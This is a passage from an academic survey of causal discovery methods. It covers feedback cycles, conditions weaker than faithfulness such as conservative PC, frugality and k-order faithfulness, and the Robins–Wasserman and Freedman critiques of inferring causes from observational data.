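Together, these facts are a sign of feedback. No set of variables separates U from P or O from W, so a search treats both U and O as neighbours of both W and P. In a graph without cycles, U and O would then have to be dependent given W and P. Claassen and Mooij (2023), in *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs*, call such patterns a hallmark of cycles. PC does not test whether U and O are independent given W and P, so it misses this one.

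In nonlinear systems, even d-separation can fail. Claassen and Mooij give an example with the same graph, in which the variables multiply each other:

C = A × D + noise

D = B × C + noise

A, B and the noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A and B are d-separated given C and D, yet they are dependent. The reason is visible in the joint density of the four variables, where φ is the density of a standard normal variable:

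φ(A) × φ(B) × φ(C − AD) × φ(D − BC) × |1 − AB|

Once C and D are known, each of the first four factors involves A or B but not both. The last factor, which comes from solving the two equations simultaneously, involves both and makes them dependent. In the linear wage example, the corresponding factor is the constant 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾, so it creates no dependence.

Pearl and Dechter claimed in 1996 that d-separation is valid for feedback among discrete variables if the noise terms determine a unique solution. Neal refuted this with a counterexample in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (2011, originally 2000). According to Claassen and Mooij, the claim holds if the equations also have a unique solution for every subset of variables that includes all the causes of its members.

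A more cautious rule, called σ-separation, covers nonlinear feedback. It works like d-separation, except that conditioning on a non-collider blocks a path only if an arrow on the path leads from that variable out of its feedback loop. In the example, the path A → C → D ← B contains the non-collider C, but C's arrow on the path leads to D, which is in the same loop, so conditioning on C does not block the path. Conditioning on the collider D opens it, so σ-separation correctly allows A and B to be dependent. In graphs without cycles, the two rules are identical.

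Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles*, build a search method on σ-separation. Claassen and Mooij report that the ordinary FCI algorithm is also correct for cyclic systems if σ-separation replaces d-separation in both the Markov condition and faithfulness. σ-separation requires each loop's equations to have a unique solution given the causes outside the loop. For systems that violate this requirement, *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) proposes another rule, p-separation, which covers all consistent models whose variables take finitely many values.

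These rules repair the Markov condition, but they do not solve the thermostat problem. The heater and the indoor temperature directly influence each other, so faithfulness based on σ-separation still requires them to be dependent. A good thermostat makes that dependence almost disappear.

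## Weaker conditions that can replace faithfulness

Faithfulness rules out every independence that the causal graph does not imply, but a causal search relies on ruling out only some of them. Several researchers have therefore looked for weaker conditions that still make it possible to learn causes from independences. Most of these researchers still assume the Markov condition, causal sufficiency and the absence of cycles. As in the earlier examples of PC, we mostly assume that the list of independences is complete and correct.

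### Splitting faithfulness in two

PC uses faithfulness when it deletes edges and again when it looks for colliders. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, which first appeared in 2006, state a separate condition for each use:

- *Adjacency-faithfulness*: two neighbours in the causal graph are dependent given every set of other variables.
- *Orientation-faithfulness*: in an unshielded triple X – Z – Y, X and Y are dependent given every set that contains Z if Z is a collider, and given every set that omits Z if it is not.

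Faithfulness implies both conditions, but together they do not imply faithfulness, because they allow accidental independences between variables further apart, such as the two ends of a four-variable chain.

The three-variable pill example violates adjacency-faithfulness because the pill directly affects thrombosis but the two are independent. The dog-bite and bomb example violates only orientation-faithfulness. Its adjacent variables are dependent, but bite and explosion are independent both unconditionally and given how the man presses the button.

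An investigator who accepts the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness can test orientation-faithfulness. Under those two assumptions, the edges that remain after PC's deletions are exactly the true ones, so the unshielded triples are correct too. The Markov condition ensures that some set of variables separates the two ends of each triple. Orientation-faithfulness requires that either all such sets contain the middle variable or none do. If only some do, orientation-faithfulness fails, and the investigator can detect this without knowing whether the middle variable is a collider. Examples like the bomb therefore count only against this testable part of faithfulness.

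### The conservative PC algorithm

Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang build this test into a modified algorithm, conservative PC, which deletes edges as PC does. Then, for each unshielded triple X – Z – Y, it checks every subset of X's neighbours and every subset of Y's neighbours to find those that separate X from Y. If no separating set contains Z, the algorithm marks Z as a collider. If all of them do, it marks Z as a non-collider. Otherwise it marks the triple as ambiguous and draws no conclusion from it.

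In the bomb example, PC wrongly concludes that the explosion influences the button. Conservative PC keeps both edges undirected and marks the triple. Its output covers the two chains, the common cause and the collider, so it includes the true chain.

Conservative PC sometimes recovers everything that independences can reveal. In the version of the pill example where the pill affects thrombosis through both a clotting chemical and pregnancy, and the two effects cancel, PC produces contradictory arrowheads. Conservative PC finds that pill use and thrombosis are separated both by the empty set and by the chemical and pregnancy together, so it marks the triples (pill, chemical, thrombosis) and (pill, pregnancy, thrombosis) as ambiguous. It also finds that only pill use separates the chemical from pregnancy, which makes thrombosis a collider between them. Because the chemical and pregnancy both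 have arrows into thrombosis, neither can be a collider between pill use and thrombosis. This resolves the ambiguity and gives the correct equivalence class.

Ramsey and colleagues prove that every edge, missing edge and arrowhead in the output of conservative PC is correct under the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness. When faithfulness holds, it returns the same graph as PC.

The extra caution also helps with finite samples. Suppose the true graph is a chain A → B → C in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.2. The correlation between A and C is then 0.04, which a test on 1,000 cases misses about three-quarters of the time. When the test misses it, PC records the empty set as separating A and C and makes B a collider. Conservative PC also tests A and C given B, usually finds them independent again, and marks the triple instead of making B a collider. In simulations where faithfulness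 held, Ramsey and colleagues found that conservative PC produced significantly fewer false arrowheads than PC and almost as many true ones, and took little extra time.

*ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions* (2019) proves that adjacency-faithfulness is also strictly weaker than faithfulness when there are hidden common causes. *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning* (Sadeghi and Soo, 2021) gives a different set of assumptions that relax faithfulness. An investigator can check most of them against the distribution, but the paper does not supply an algorithm.

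Conservative PC does not help with the three-variable pill example. It deletes the true edge between pill use and thrombosis, finds that only the empty set separates them, and outputs the same wrong collider as PC.

### Triangle-faithfulness

Adjacency-faithfulness rules out cancellation for every edge, while triangle-faithfulness does so only for edges in triangles, where a direct influence can be cancelled by influence along a path through one other variable. Suppose X, Y and Z are all adjacent to one another. If Z is not a collider between X and Y, triangle-faithfulness requires X and Y to be dependent given every set of other variables that omits Z. If Z is a collider, they must be dependent given every set that contains Z. By Zhang and Spirtes's theorem, discussed earlier, any remaining failure of faithfulness is detectable if the Markov, minimality and triangle-faithfulness conditions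 hold.

Spirtes and Zhang's Very Conservative SGS algorithm can detect the detectable failures of faithfulness. It treats each edge it deletes as provisional. If two variables are the ends of an ambiguous triple, it confirms that they are not neighbours, because triangle-faithfulness rules out that pattern between neighbours. It confirms all the other missing edges if every graph that fits its output satisfies the Markov condition.

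The check matters in another version of the pill example, from Forster, Raskutti and colleagues (2018), in *The Frugal Inference of Causal Relations*. Pregnancy raises the level of a chemical H in the blood, and H causes thrombosis:

P = −0.5B + noise

H = P + noise

T = 0.4B + 0.8H + noise

Pill use and thrombosis are independent, since 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0. PC and conservative PC both delete the edge between them and return the undirected chain B – P – H – T. That chain implies that pill use and thrombosis are independent given pregnancy, but they are not. Very Conservative SGS detects the conflict and leaves the missing edges unconfirmed, so its output still allows for a direct effect of the pill on thrombosis.

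This caution makes the algorithm slow, because it searches every conditioning set, as SGS does, and the number of graphs to check can double with each ambiguous triple. The algorithm can also fail to confirm a correct answer. In one of Spirtes and Zhang's examples, four variables form a ring and every missing edge is correct, but the algorithm confirms only some of the missing edges because one of the three candidate patterns fails the Markov check. They conjecture that it would be enough for one candidate to pass.

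To get guarantees for finite samples, Spirtes and Zhang replace triangle-faithfulness with *k-triangle-faithfulness*. This applies the k-Constraint described earlier to triangles only, with the same conditioning sets as triangle-faithfulness. Like the k-Constraint, it allows weak arrows. Spirtes and Zhang prove two results about uniform consistency for a fixed number of variables, provided no variable is almost determined by the others:

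1. A conservative version of SGS is uniformly consistent about the edges it keeps and the arrowheads it draws, as long as a missing edge counts as no conclusion.
2. A procedure that adds the Markov check and then estimates the sizes of the effects is uniformly consistent too, although it may answer "unknown".

They admit that it is unclear whether the condition is substantially more likely to hold than strong faithfulness.

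### The fewest arrows

Forster and colleagues propose *frugality*, the rule of choosing a graph with the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the Markov condition. They assume that all the independences are known without error. Raskutti and Uhler (2013), in *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations*, turn the same idea into an algorithm.

When faithfulness holds, frugality picks out the same equivalence class of graphs as faithfulness does. Neighbours in a faithful graph are dependent given every set of other variables, so any graph that satisfies the Markov condition must join them too. Such a graph has at least as many arrows as the faithful graph, and if it has the same number, it has the same skeleton. By orientation-faithfulness, it also has the same unshielded colliders, so the two graphs are equivalent.

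Frugality can also succeed where faithfulness fails. In an example from Forster and colleagues, intelligent people tend to go to schools that teach networking, and both intelligence and networking help to win a Nobel Prize. As with the pill, we can treat everything as continuous and use independent noise with variance 1:

School = 0.5 IQ + noise

Network = School + noise

Prize = IQ + Network + noise

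The graph implies that IQ and Network are independent given School, and that School and Prize are independent given IQ and Network. There is one accidental independence as well. The covariance of IQ and School is 0.5, but given Prize it becomes

0.5 − (1.5 × 1.75)/5.25 = 0

Conditioning on the collider creates a negative dependence that exactly offsets the positive effect of IQ on School. PC therefore deletes a true edge and returns IQ → Prize ← Network – School, which wrongly implies that IQ and School are unconditionally independent. Conservative PC makes the same mistake, and no graph is faithful to this distribution.

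Raskutti and Uhler's *sparsest permutation* algorithm goes through every causal order of the variables. For each order, it draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one unless the two are independent given all the other variables that precede the later one. The resulting graph satisfies the Markov condition if every combination of values has positive probability. The algorithm keeps the graphs with the fewest arrows.

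The order IQ, School, Network, Prize gives the true graph, with four arrows. The order IQ, Prize, School, Network exploits the accidental independence to omit the arrow between IQ and School, but it then needs two arrows that the true graph lacks, for a total of five. Of the 24 orders, 4 give four arrows, 12 give five and 8 give six. All four of the sparsest results are in the true equivalence class, so frugality finds the right answer. (Forster and colleagues say that the class contains only the true graph. In fact it contains three, because IQ, School and Network could also form a common cause or the reverse chain.)

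Raskutti and Uhler prove that their algorithm succeeds exactly when the true graph has fewer arrows than every other graph that satisfies the Markov condition and lies outside its equivalence class. Adjacency-faithfulness and orientation-faithfulness together guarantee this condition, but the Nobel example shows that they are not necessary for it.

Sometimes the sparsest graphs belong to different classes. In the pill example with the chemical H, the true graph has four arrows, but so does a graph in which pill use and thrombosis cause H, and pill use and H cause pregnancy. An investigator who knows that the thrombosis came last can rule out the second graph. Raskutti and Uhler show that if triangle-faithfulness holds and accidental independences arise only from cancelling paths, the output always includes the correct class, so if it contains only one class, that class is correct.

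In their simulations with up to eight variables, the algorithm recovered the true skeleton more often than PC, SGS and two other standard methods. But it can get the skeleton wrong when a test falsely finds a dependence. Suppose the true graph is a chain of four variables and a test wrongly finds the two ends dependent given both middle variables. Every ordering of the variables then produces a graph with at least four arrows, one more than the true graph has. SGS still gets the skeleton right, because it removes the edge between the two ends after finding them independent given just one of the middle variables.

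### When the sparsest graph is wrong

In the three-variable pill example, the only independence is between pill use and thrombosis. The two orders that put pregnancy last omit the arrow between those two variables and give B → P ← T, which has two arrows. The other four orders give graphs with three arrows. Frugality therefore selects the false graph, as faithfulness does.

The same happens whenever a distribution is faithful to a wrong graph, because that graph's Markov equivalence class is then the uniquely sparsest one, by the proof above. Assuming frugality therefore doesn't correct the search's error in the thermostat example, where the data are faithful to a graph in which the heater and the indoor temperature cause the weather.

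Frugality can also mislead where assuming faithfulness would reveal a problem. Suppose the true graph in the Nobel example were the five-arrow one, and the two independences it does not imply were accidents. The list of independences would be the same. An investigator who assumed faithfulness would find no acceptable graph, while one who assumed frugality would confidently choose a wrong one. Forster and colleagues say that the choice between the two assumptions depends partly on whether one cares more about avoiding false conclusions or finding true ones.

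Their positive argument for frugality is that sparser graphs are more informative. Each arrow deleted from a complete graph adds one independence that does not follow from the earlier ones, and together these imply all the graph's other independencies. A sparser graph therefore has more implications that data could refute. This is a good reason to test the sparsest graph first, but in the pill example the sparsest graph is false even though it passes every test of independence.

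*Causal Razors* (Lam, 2023) compares two measures of a graph's simplicity, the number of arrows and the number of parameters. In linear models with normal noise the two agree, because each arrow has one coefficient. They can disagree when the variables are two-valued. A graph in which four independent causes share one effect has four arrows and needs 20 probabilities, while a five-variable graph with seven arrows and at most two parents per variable needs no more than 15. Lam constructs a distribution for which the graph with fewer arrows has more parameters than a denser graph that also satisfies the Markov condition. An investigator then has to decide which measure to use, and in many search programs the scoring rule determines the choice.

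### Searching over orders

Checking every order soon becomes impossible as variables are added, since ten variables have 3.6 million orders and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Practical programs start from one order and keep rearranging it as long as the graph improves.

Such a search can get stuck. An early version was the greedy sparsest permutation algorithm, whose developers believed it could be correct when faithfulness failed. But Lam reports a 2022 result showing that, when faithfulness fails, the search can stop at a graph with more arrows than necessary because no other graph implies all the same independences and more. The five-arrow graph in the Nobel example has this property. A greedy search may therefore need stronger assumptions than frugality to find the graph with the fewest arrows.

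Three newer programs are designed to avoid these traps. GRaSP, which Lam, Bryan Andrews and Joseph Ramsey published in 2022, allows a wider range of moves. In their simulations it was accurate even on dense graphs and on graphs with more than 100 variables. BOSS, from 2023, repeatedly moves a single variable to the best position in the order, and its developers applied it to brain scans with hundreds of densely connected variables. FLOP, from 2026, disturbs a finished order and searches again. In simulations by Kugler and colleagues, it did better than DirectLiNGAM on random graphs but worse on chains without colliders.

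For linear models with normal noise, these programs usually score a graph by how well it fits, minus a penalty for each parameter. Raskutti and Uhler show that, given the true covariances, an exhaustive search with this kind of penalty is equivalent to finding the sparsest graph. The programs therefore share frugality's weakness. In the pill example, the wrong graph fits perfectly with five parameters and the true graph has six, so even an exhaustive search with unlimited data would choose the wrong graph.

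### Correlations instead of independences

FLOP uses only variances and covariances, as does PC with its usual test. Outside linear models with normal noise, such programs need *covariance-faithfulness*, which means that the partial correlation between two variables given a set is zero if and only if the set d-separates them. For jointly normal variables, this is the same as the Markov condition and faithfulness together. Kugler and colleagues give two examples showing that when the variables are not jointly normal, neither faithfulness nor covariance-faithfulness implies the other.

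Their example of faithfulness without covariance-faithfulness has three variables:

Y = X + noise

Z = 2X − Y + noise

Suppose X and both noise terms are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The covariance of Y and Z is zero. But Z can be 3 or −3 only when Y is 0, so Y and Z are dependent. The distribution is therefore faithful to the true graph, which joins all three variables. A program that relies on correlations would delete the edge between Y and Z and wrongly make X their common effect.

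In the opposite example, faithfulness fails but covariance-faithfulness holds. X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Y averages −3 when X is 0 or 1, and 0 when X is 2. Z averages −3 when X is 0, and −2 otherwise. Y and Z each also add their own fair coin toss, worth +1 or −1, and Y influences Z by flipping the sign of Z's toss whenever Y is negative. Z's toss is still fair whatever the value of Y, so Y and Z are independent given X, which violates faithfulness. Their partial correlation given X is about −0.13, because their averages do not change linearly with X. All the other correlations and partial correlations are also nonzero, so covariance-faithfulness holds.

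This second example proves the logical point, but it gives little reason to rely on correlations. The arrow from Y to Z does not affect the distribution, and setting Y would not change the probabilities for Z. If the toss never flipped, the arrow would be absent but the partial correlation would still be −0.13, so a program that relied on correlations would keep a false edge.

Kugler and colleagues see no principled reason to prefer faithfulness to covariance-faithfulness, since the original zero-volume argument concerned linear models with normal noise and supports both conditions equally. However, the newer theorem of Boeken, Forré and Mooij, which covers distributions in general, is about faithfulness only. Kugler and colleagues also suggest that covariance-faithfulness may explain why FLOP performs about as well with non-normal noise as with normal noise.

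### Causes that act only in combination

Parity relations violate adjacency-faithfulness, as in the example of the bell that rings when two fair coins match. Frugality still narrows the possibilities to the three graphs with a single collider, whereas no graph satisfies faithfulness. The condition on triples described earlier also handles the two coins, but it fails if the bell depends on whether the number of heads among *three* coins is odd, because the bell is then independent of any two coins taken together.

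Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026) extend the idea to larger combinations in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*. Their *k-order faithfulness* requires that, for any two neighbours, conditioning on some set of at most k other variables makes the two dependent, and that they stay dependent whatever else one also conditions on. With k = 0 this is adjacency-faithfulness. The two-coin bell needs k = 1 and the three-coin bell needs k = 2.

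Their algorithm, kOMB, looks for a variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that separates it from all the rest. In a causal graph, this set consists of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. On a three-coin parity function that gave the right output 90% of the time, kOMB with k = 2 found every blanket correctly from 100 cases. With k = 1, its accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.05.

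Higher orders also helped when faithfulness held but the sample was small. For a function that is usually 1 when exactly one of three inputs is 1, the score rose from 0.28 with k = 0 to 1 with k = 2. The benefit depends on having enough cases for the larger conditioning sets. With 5,000 cases from Barley, a benchmark network whose variables have many possible values, Lee and colleagues got a score of 0.52 with k = 1 but 0.31 with k = 2, and the running time rose from about one minute to more than five. The best existing method they report scored 0.34 in about a second. A Markov blanket also doesn't identify which of its members are causes, so a search for the causal graph would still need further steps.

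### How the conditions compare

The table assumes the Markov condition throughout. A condition is "testable" if an investigator could check it without knowing the true graph, given a perfect list of independences (or, for covariance-faithfulness, of zero partial correlations).

| Condition | Relation to the others | Testable? | What a search can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Implies adjacency-, orientation- and triangle-faithfulness, and that the true graph is in the uniquely sparsest class | In part: the list may fit no graph | The equivalence class |
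| Adjacency-faithfulness | Follows from faithfulness; implies triangle-faithfulness and minimality | In part | All edges, and the arrowheads not left ambiguous |
| Orientation-faithfulness | Follows from faithfulness | Yes, given adjacency-faithfulness | With adjacency-faithfulness, the equivalence class |
| Triangle-faithfulness, with minimality | Follows from adjacency-faithfulness | No: the pill example violates it undetectably | Some edges and arrowheads; missing edges only if confirmed |
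| k-triangle-faithfulness | Stronger than triangle-faithfulness, weaker than strong faithfulness | No | Some edges, arrowheads and effect sizes, with a uniform guarantee |
| True graph in the uniquely sparsest class | Follows from adjacency- and orientation-faithfulness together | In part: a tie shows that it fails | The equivalence class, if the search is exhaustive |
| Covariance-faithfulness | Same as faithfulness for jointly normal variables; otherwise neither implies the other | In part | The equivalence class, from covariances alone |
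| k-order faithfulness | For neighbours, k = 0 is adjacency-faithfulness; larger k is weaker | No general test | Markov blankets, without arrowheads |

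## Whether observational data can suffice without experiments or background knowledge

Faithfulness and most of its weaker replacements are meant to let an investigator draw causal conclusions from independences alone. In its most ambitious form, the claim is that someone who knows nothing else about a subject could learn from enough observations whether one variable causes another. Several statisticians reject this claim. They mostly accept the theorems behind it but disagree with its proponents about how likely unmeasured common causes are before anyone looks at the data.

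### When common causes are likely beforehand

Investigators who find no correlation between X and a later variable Y must assume faithfulness to infer that X does not affect Y. Faithfulness rules out an unmeasured common cause that exactly hides an effect. In *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*, the statisticians Robins and Wasserman argue that anyone who relies on this also implicitly assumes that the probability of no unmeasured common cause is not small relative to the sample size.

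A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let p be the prior probability that X and Y have no common cause, and suppose X affects Y with probability 1/2 either way. If there is no common cause and no effect, the true correlation is zero. In every other case, suppose all correlations between −1 and 1 are equally likely. If a sample of n people then shows a correlation of zero, the odds that X does not affect Y are

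1 + p(L − 1) to 1

where L, about 0.8√n, measures how much better a true correlation of zero explains the result than a correlation that could have been anything. Before the study, the odds were 1 to 1.

| Prior probability of no common cause | Odds against an effect, 1,000 people | Odds against an effect, 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 13 to 1 | 400 to 1 |
| 1/100 | 1.2 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
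| 1/1,000 | 1.02 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

In the last row, the investigator would need about 130 million people to reach odds of 10 to 1. Robins and Wasserman prove a general version, in which p shrinks as the sample grows. If it shrinks fast enough, the data never determine whether X affects Y, even though every distribution is faithful. Robins and colleagues explain that the shrinking prior represents a belief that is small compared with the amount of data, not one that literally changes with the sample size.

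Robins and Wasserman think that practising epidemiologists, economists and social scientists believe, with good reason, that the two variables in a study probably share a common cause, because the world contains so many potential ones. If there are 100 candidates and each has an independent 5% chance of influencing both variables, the chance that none does is 0.6%. Robins and Wasserman conclude that observational studies can never reliably establish or rule out small effects, and that even a fairly large association does not justify a causal conclusion without knowledge of the subject.

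In a 1999 reply in the same volume, Glymour, Spirtes and Thomas Richardson defended the possibility that Robins and Wasserman had denied. The 2003 paper on uniform consistency, by Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman, has authors from both sides. It treats the disagreement as one about priors, and says that which prior is more reasonable depends on knowledge of the subject. That seems to concede the sceptics' main point, because an investigator who needs such knowledge to choose a prior is relying on background knowledge.

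The defenders could still answer that data can inform the prior. In the calculation above, with a million people, about 24% of pairs of variables would pass a test for independence if p were 1/2, but only about 0.24% if p were 1/1,000. An investigator with many variables could therefore count the pairs that pass to help estimate p. The count is hard to interpret, though, because many weak common causes would produce many tiny correlations that look like zeros.

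### What one independence is supposed to rule out

Faithfulness can also support the conclusion that one variable causes another. Suppose X comes before Y and Y before Z. All three are dependent on one another, but X and Z are independent given Y. If something unmeasured influenced both Y and Z, Y would be a collider between it and X, and conditioning on Y would make X and Z dependent. Under faithfulness, this conditional independence rules out any common cause of Y and Z, so all of the association between them must be causal.

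The lecture notes *Causal Inference* ridicule this reasoning for implying that there are no confounding variables in the universe. That overstates the implication, since the independence allows any number of common causes of X and Y. But it is remarkable that one independence should rule out every unmeasured common cause of Y and Z.

The following system, in which U is unmeasured and every variable has variance 1, shows how the inference can go wrong:

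X = 0.71U + noise

Y = 0.71U + noise

Z = −0.5X + 1.06U + noise

Y has no effect on Z. The correlations are 0.5 between X and Y, 0.5 between Y and Z, and 0.25 between X and Z. Since 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5, X and Z are independent given Y, so an investigator who assumes faithfulness will wrongly conclude that Y raises Z by 0.5 per unit.

The statistician Freedman pointed out that the causal conclusion drawn from this pattern depends on the independence being exact. If the covariance of X and Z given Y is zero, faithfulness implies that the association between Y and Z is purely causal. If it is 0.00001, faithfulness does not imply this, and U may account for all of the association. No sample of realistic size could distinguish the two cases. Freedman also asked why, given an exact independence, an exact cancellation should be so much less likely than the complete absence of common causes. Robins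 and Wasserman's priors make that question precise.

### The social-science applications

Critics also examined what happened when Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines applied their methods to real data. One case involved Timberlake and Williams's study of whether foreign investment leads governments to exclude citizens from politics. Across 72 countries, foreign investment and political exclusion had a correlation of −0.175, but the coefficient of foreign investment was positive and statistically significant in a regression that also included energy development and civil liberties. Timberlake and Williams concluded that foreign investment promotes political exclusion.

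Spirtes and colleagues objected that the observed correlation of −0.175 is no larger than chance would produce. If the true correlation is zero, Timberlake and Williams's model can explain it only through a cancellation, which violates faithfulness. Freedman replied that the calculation treats the 72 countries as a random sample from a larger set, which they are not. He added that even if they were, a true correlation of −0.175 or 0.00001 would fit the data about as well as zero, and the model would be faithful with either value.

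Glymour (1999), in *Rabbit Hunting*, a reply to Cartwright, relies on different evidence, two partial correlations close to zero. Computed from the published correlations, the partial correlation between exclusion and investment given energy development is about −0.02, and that between energy development and civil liberties given exclusion is about −0.03. Glymour's group proposed causal graphs that imply both independences, whereas the regression model reproduces them only if its coefficients take particular values. Glymour claimed only that these graphs explained the data better, not that any of them was true. With 72 cases, however, the first partial correlation could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.21. The example is a good warning against reading regression coefficients as causal effects, but it is weak evidence about foreign investment.

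Freedman ran the group's TETRAD program on another data set, about the age at which women have their first child, and got a graph in which race and religion cause the region where a woman grew up. The equation for region also makes no sense, because region takes only two values (South or not), but the equation adds normal noise, which can take any value.

Freedman and Humphreys (1999), in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?*, conclude that the theorems have no implications for samples of realistic size and that the examples indicate failure. In an earlier round of the exchange, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had answered a review of their book in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search*. Glymour admits that only one application in the group's 1987 book was independently confirmed, and adds, "Perhaps we were lucky." In that application,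 the method worked out the order of the questions in a well-known questionnaire.

Freedman sums up the objection with Cartwright's slogan, "No causes in, no causes out." Constraint-based search yields causal conclusions only because the Markov and faithfulness conditions are already claims about causes, a point Dawid also makes. The slogan is correct, but it does not show that search is useless. Search uses a general claim about how causes relate to probabilities to infer a specific one, such as that wet pavements make people slip. The inference is worthwhile if the general claim is more secure than the specific one, but Freedman's examples suggest that in the social sciences it often is not.

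Freedman preferred to test for a suspected common cause with data rather than assume there was none. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a genetic factor might make people both smoke and fall ill. Epidemiologists tested this by studying twins, who share genes, and Freedman judged in 1997 that the results on heart disease and total mortality made Fisher's hypothesis untenable.

This approach needs a specific suspect and people who know the subject. Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues argue in *Automated Search for Causal Relations* that modern data often come with neither. Statistics books used to present examples with fewer than ten variables and some plausible background knowledge, whereas climate records, brain scans and gene measurements can involve tens of thousands of variables about which people know little. For such data, automated search may be the only practical way to choose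 which experiments to run. Choosing experiments depends much less on the Markov and Faithfulness conditions holding than proving a causal claim does.

### What randomizing a variable adds

When an experimenter sets a variable by lottery, no other variable influences it, so the arrows into it disappear from the causal graph. In the smoking example from Robins and colleagues, smoking has an effect of 0.72 on disease, but an unmeasured common cause exactly cancels it, leaving zero covariance between the two. If a lottery decided who smokes, the common cause would no longer influence smoking, and the covariance would rise to 0.72, which would reveal the cancellation.

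Randomizing the pill does not reveal the cancellation in the pill example, because both routes to thrombosis start from the pill. In the three-variable version, each unit of pill use B lowers pregnancy P by 0.5 and raises thrombosis T by 0.4, and each unit of P raises T by 0.8, so B's two effects on T cancel. B has no parents whose influence randomization could remove, so assigning pills by lottery leaves the model unchanged. The experiment shows that the pill reduces pregnancy and has no net effect on thrombosis.

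To separate the routes, an experimenter must intervene on pregnancy too. If the experimenter sets P to the same value for everyone, the equation for pregnancy no longer applies, and T changes by 0.4 for each unit of B. The correlation between pill use and thrombosis is 0.37, and a trial with about 28 women would have an even chance of detecting it. If the experimenter instead sets P by a second lottery, thrombosis also rises by 0.8 for each unit of P. PC's graph, in which thrombosis causes pregnancy, predicts no effect on thrombosis in either experiment. Together with the lottery for pills, these results identify all three arrows.

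No one could run the second lottery, and the obvious substitute is to compare women with the same value of P statistically. This gives the right answer only if nothing unmeasured affects both pregnancy and thrombosis. Suppose smoking S makes pregnancy less likely and thrombosis more likely:

P = −0.5B − 0.5S + noise

T = 0.4B + 0.8P + 0.5S + noise

where S and B are independent with variance 1. The net effect of the pill is still zero, and an intervention on P would still reveal the direct effect of 0.4. But a regression of T on B and P gives the pill a coefficient of 0.275, because conditioning on pregnancy, a collider, makes pill use and smoking dependent. An experiment that holds pregnancy fixed avoids this because it removes the arrow from smoking to pregnancy.

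The same issue arose in a real trial in Texas and Georgia, where officials gave monthly payments for six months to randomly chosen people who had just left prison. After a year, the rearrest rate in each state was the same with and without payments. According to Glymour, the project leaders nevertheless concluded that payments reduce crime. They reasoned that payments discourage work and unemployment leads to crime, so the payments must also have prevented enough crime to offset the increase. The sociologist Hans Zeisel believed the payments had no effect and resigned from the project's committee in protest. Glymour agrees that Zeisel's conclusion was better but denies that the trial alone established it, because random assignment cannot rule out two causal paths that cancel.

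Cartwright replied that researchers should test whether unemployment leads to crime, not settle the question by a preference for simple graphs. She is right about the separate routes, and the project could have examined them if it had recorded who found work. But Glymour has a point that if nobody may ever set aside a possible cancellation, no trial that found no difference could show that a treatment does nothing. The net effect is enough for deciding whether to repeat these payments, and the trial measures it without assuming faithfulness.

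Experiments still rely on part of the Markov condition. Attributing a difference between the groups to the treatment requires assuming that the lottery is independent of everything it does not influence and that it affects the outcome only through the treatment. The pregnancy experiment also requires modularity, the assumption that fixing P leaves the equation for thrombosis unchanged. Experiments do not need the rest of the Markov condition, which says that parents screen off their effects from one another. Faithfulness is needed only to conclude from a net effect of zero that the treatment does not affect the outcome along any causal path.

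### Systems with known causal links

Cases where investigators already know the causal links test the conditions harder. The simplest is the Armed Forces Qualification Test, whose total score was, by a fixed formula, half the numerical operations score plus the scores for arithmetic reasoning, word knowledge and paragraph comprehension. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines ran PC on the totals and seven subtest scores for 6,224 people. The seven subtests were the first three components and four that were not in the formula; paragraph comprehension was missing. With the constraint that the total does not cause the subtests, PC picked out exactly the three components in the data. Freedman reports that without this constraint TETRAD made the total a cause of the subtests. Even with it, the program's graph of the subtests contained a cycle, which the method assumes cannot exist.

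PC's correct answer seems to have depended on a failure of faithfulness. Mathematical knowledge is not a component of the total, but it presumably shares a cause, such as general ability, with paragraph comprehension, which is a component. If so, no set of the measured subtests d-separates mathematical knowledge from the total, and faithfulness requires the two to be dependent given every such set. In Freedman's regression they are dependent given the other six subtests, with a coefficient 8.7 standard errors from zero. PC removed the edge between them because its test did not detect a dependence given some smaller set. Either they were independent given that set by coincidence, or their dependence was too weak for the test to detect.

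Biologists know some causal links in cells because they can block particular molecules. In 2005 Karen Sachs and colleagues measured 11 proteins and lipids in thousands of individual human immune cells, some of them treated with chemicals that activate or inhibit particular molecules. A search for causal links using both treated and untreated cells produced 17 arrows, 15 of which biologists already accepted, and missed three other accepted links. A follow-up experiment supported one of the less established arrows. These results are encouraging, but they do not show what observation alone can achieve, because the search used interventions.

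Joris Mooij and Tom Heskes (2013) later reanalyzed the same data with models that allow feedback and found evidence of loops. These models also described the measurements more accurately than acyclic models of similar complexity. If the cells contain loops, no acyclic graph of these molecules is correct, and the usual local Markov condition is not guaranteed to hold. The three missed links are less informative about faithfulness, because a missing dependence could mean that two routes cancel, that the link is weak, or that it was inactive in these cells.

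Sofia Triantafillou and colleagues (2017) applied two causal discovery methods to a large public collection of signalling-protein measurements from human immune cells, including cells exposed to several kinds of perturbation. The predictions were reproducible across data sets from two independent studies but often disagreed with KEGG, a standard database of known pathways. Because the predictions were reproducible, sampling error is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. A violation that occurs in both studies, such as feedback or an unmeasured common cause, could still explain it, as could errors or gaps in the database. Kugler and colleagues cite this study when they say that mechanistic relationships naturally violate faithfulness.

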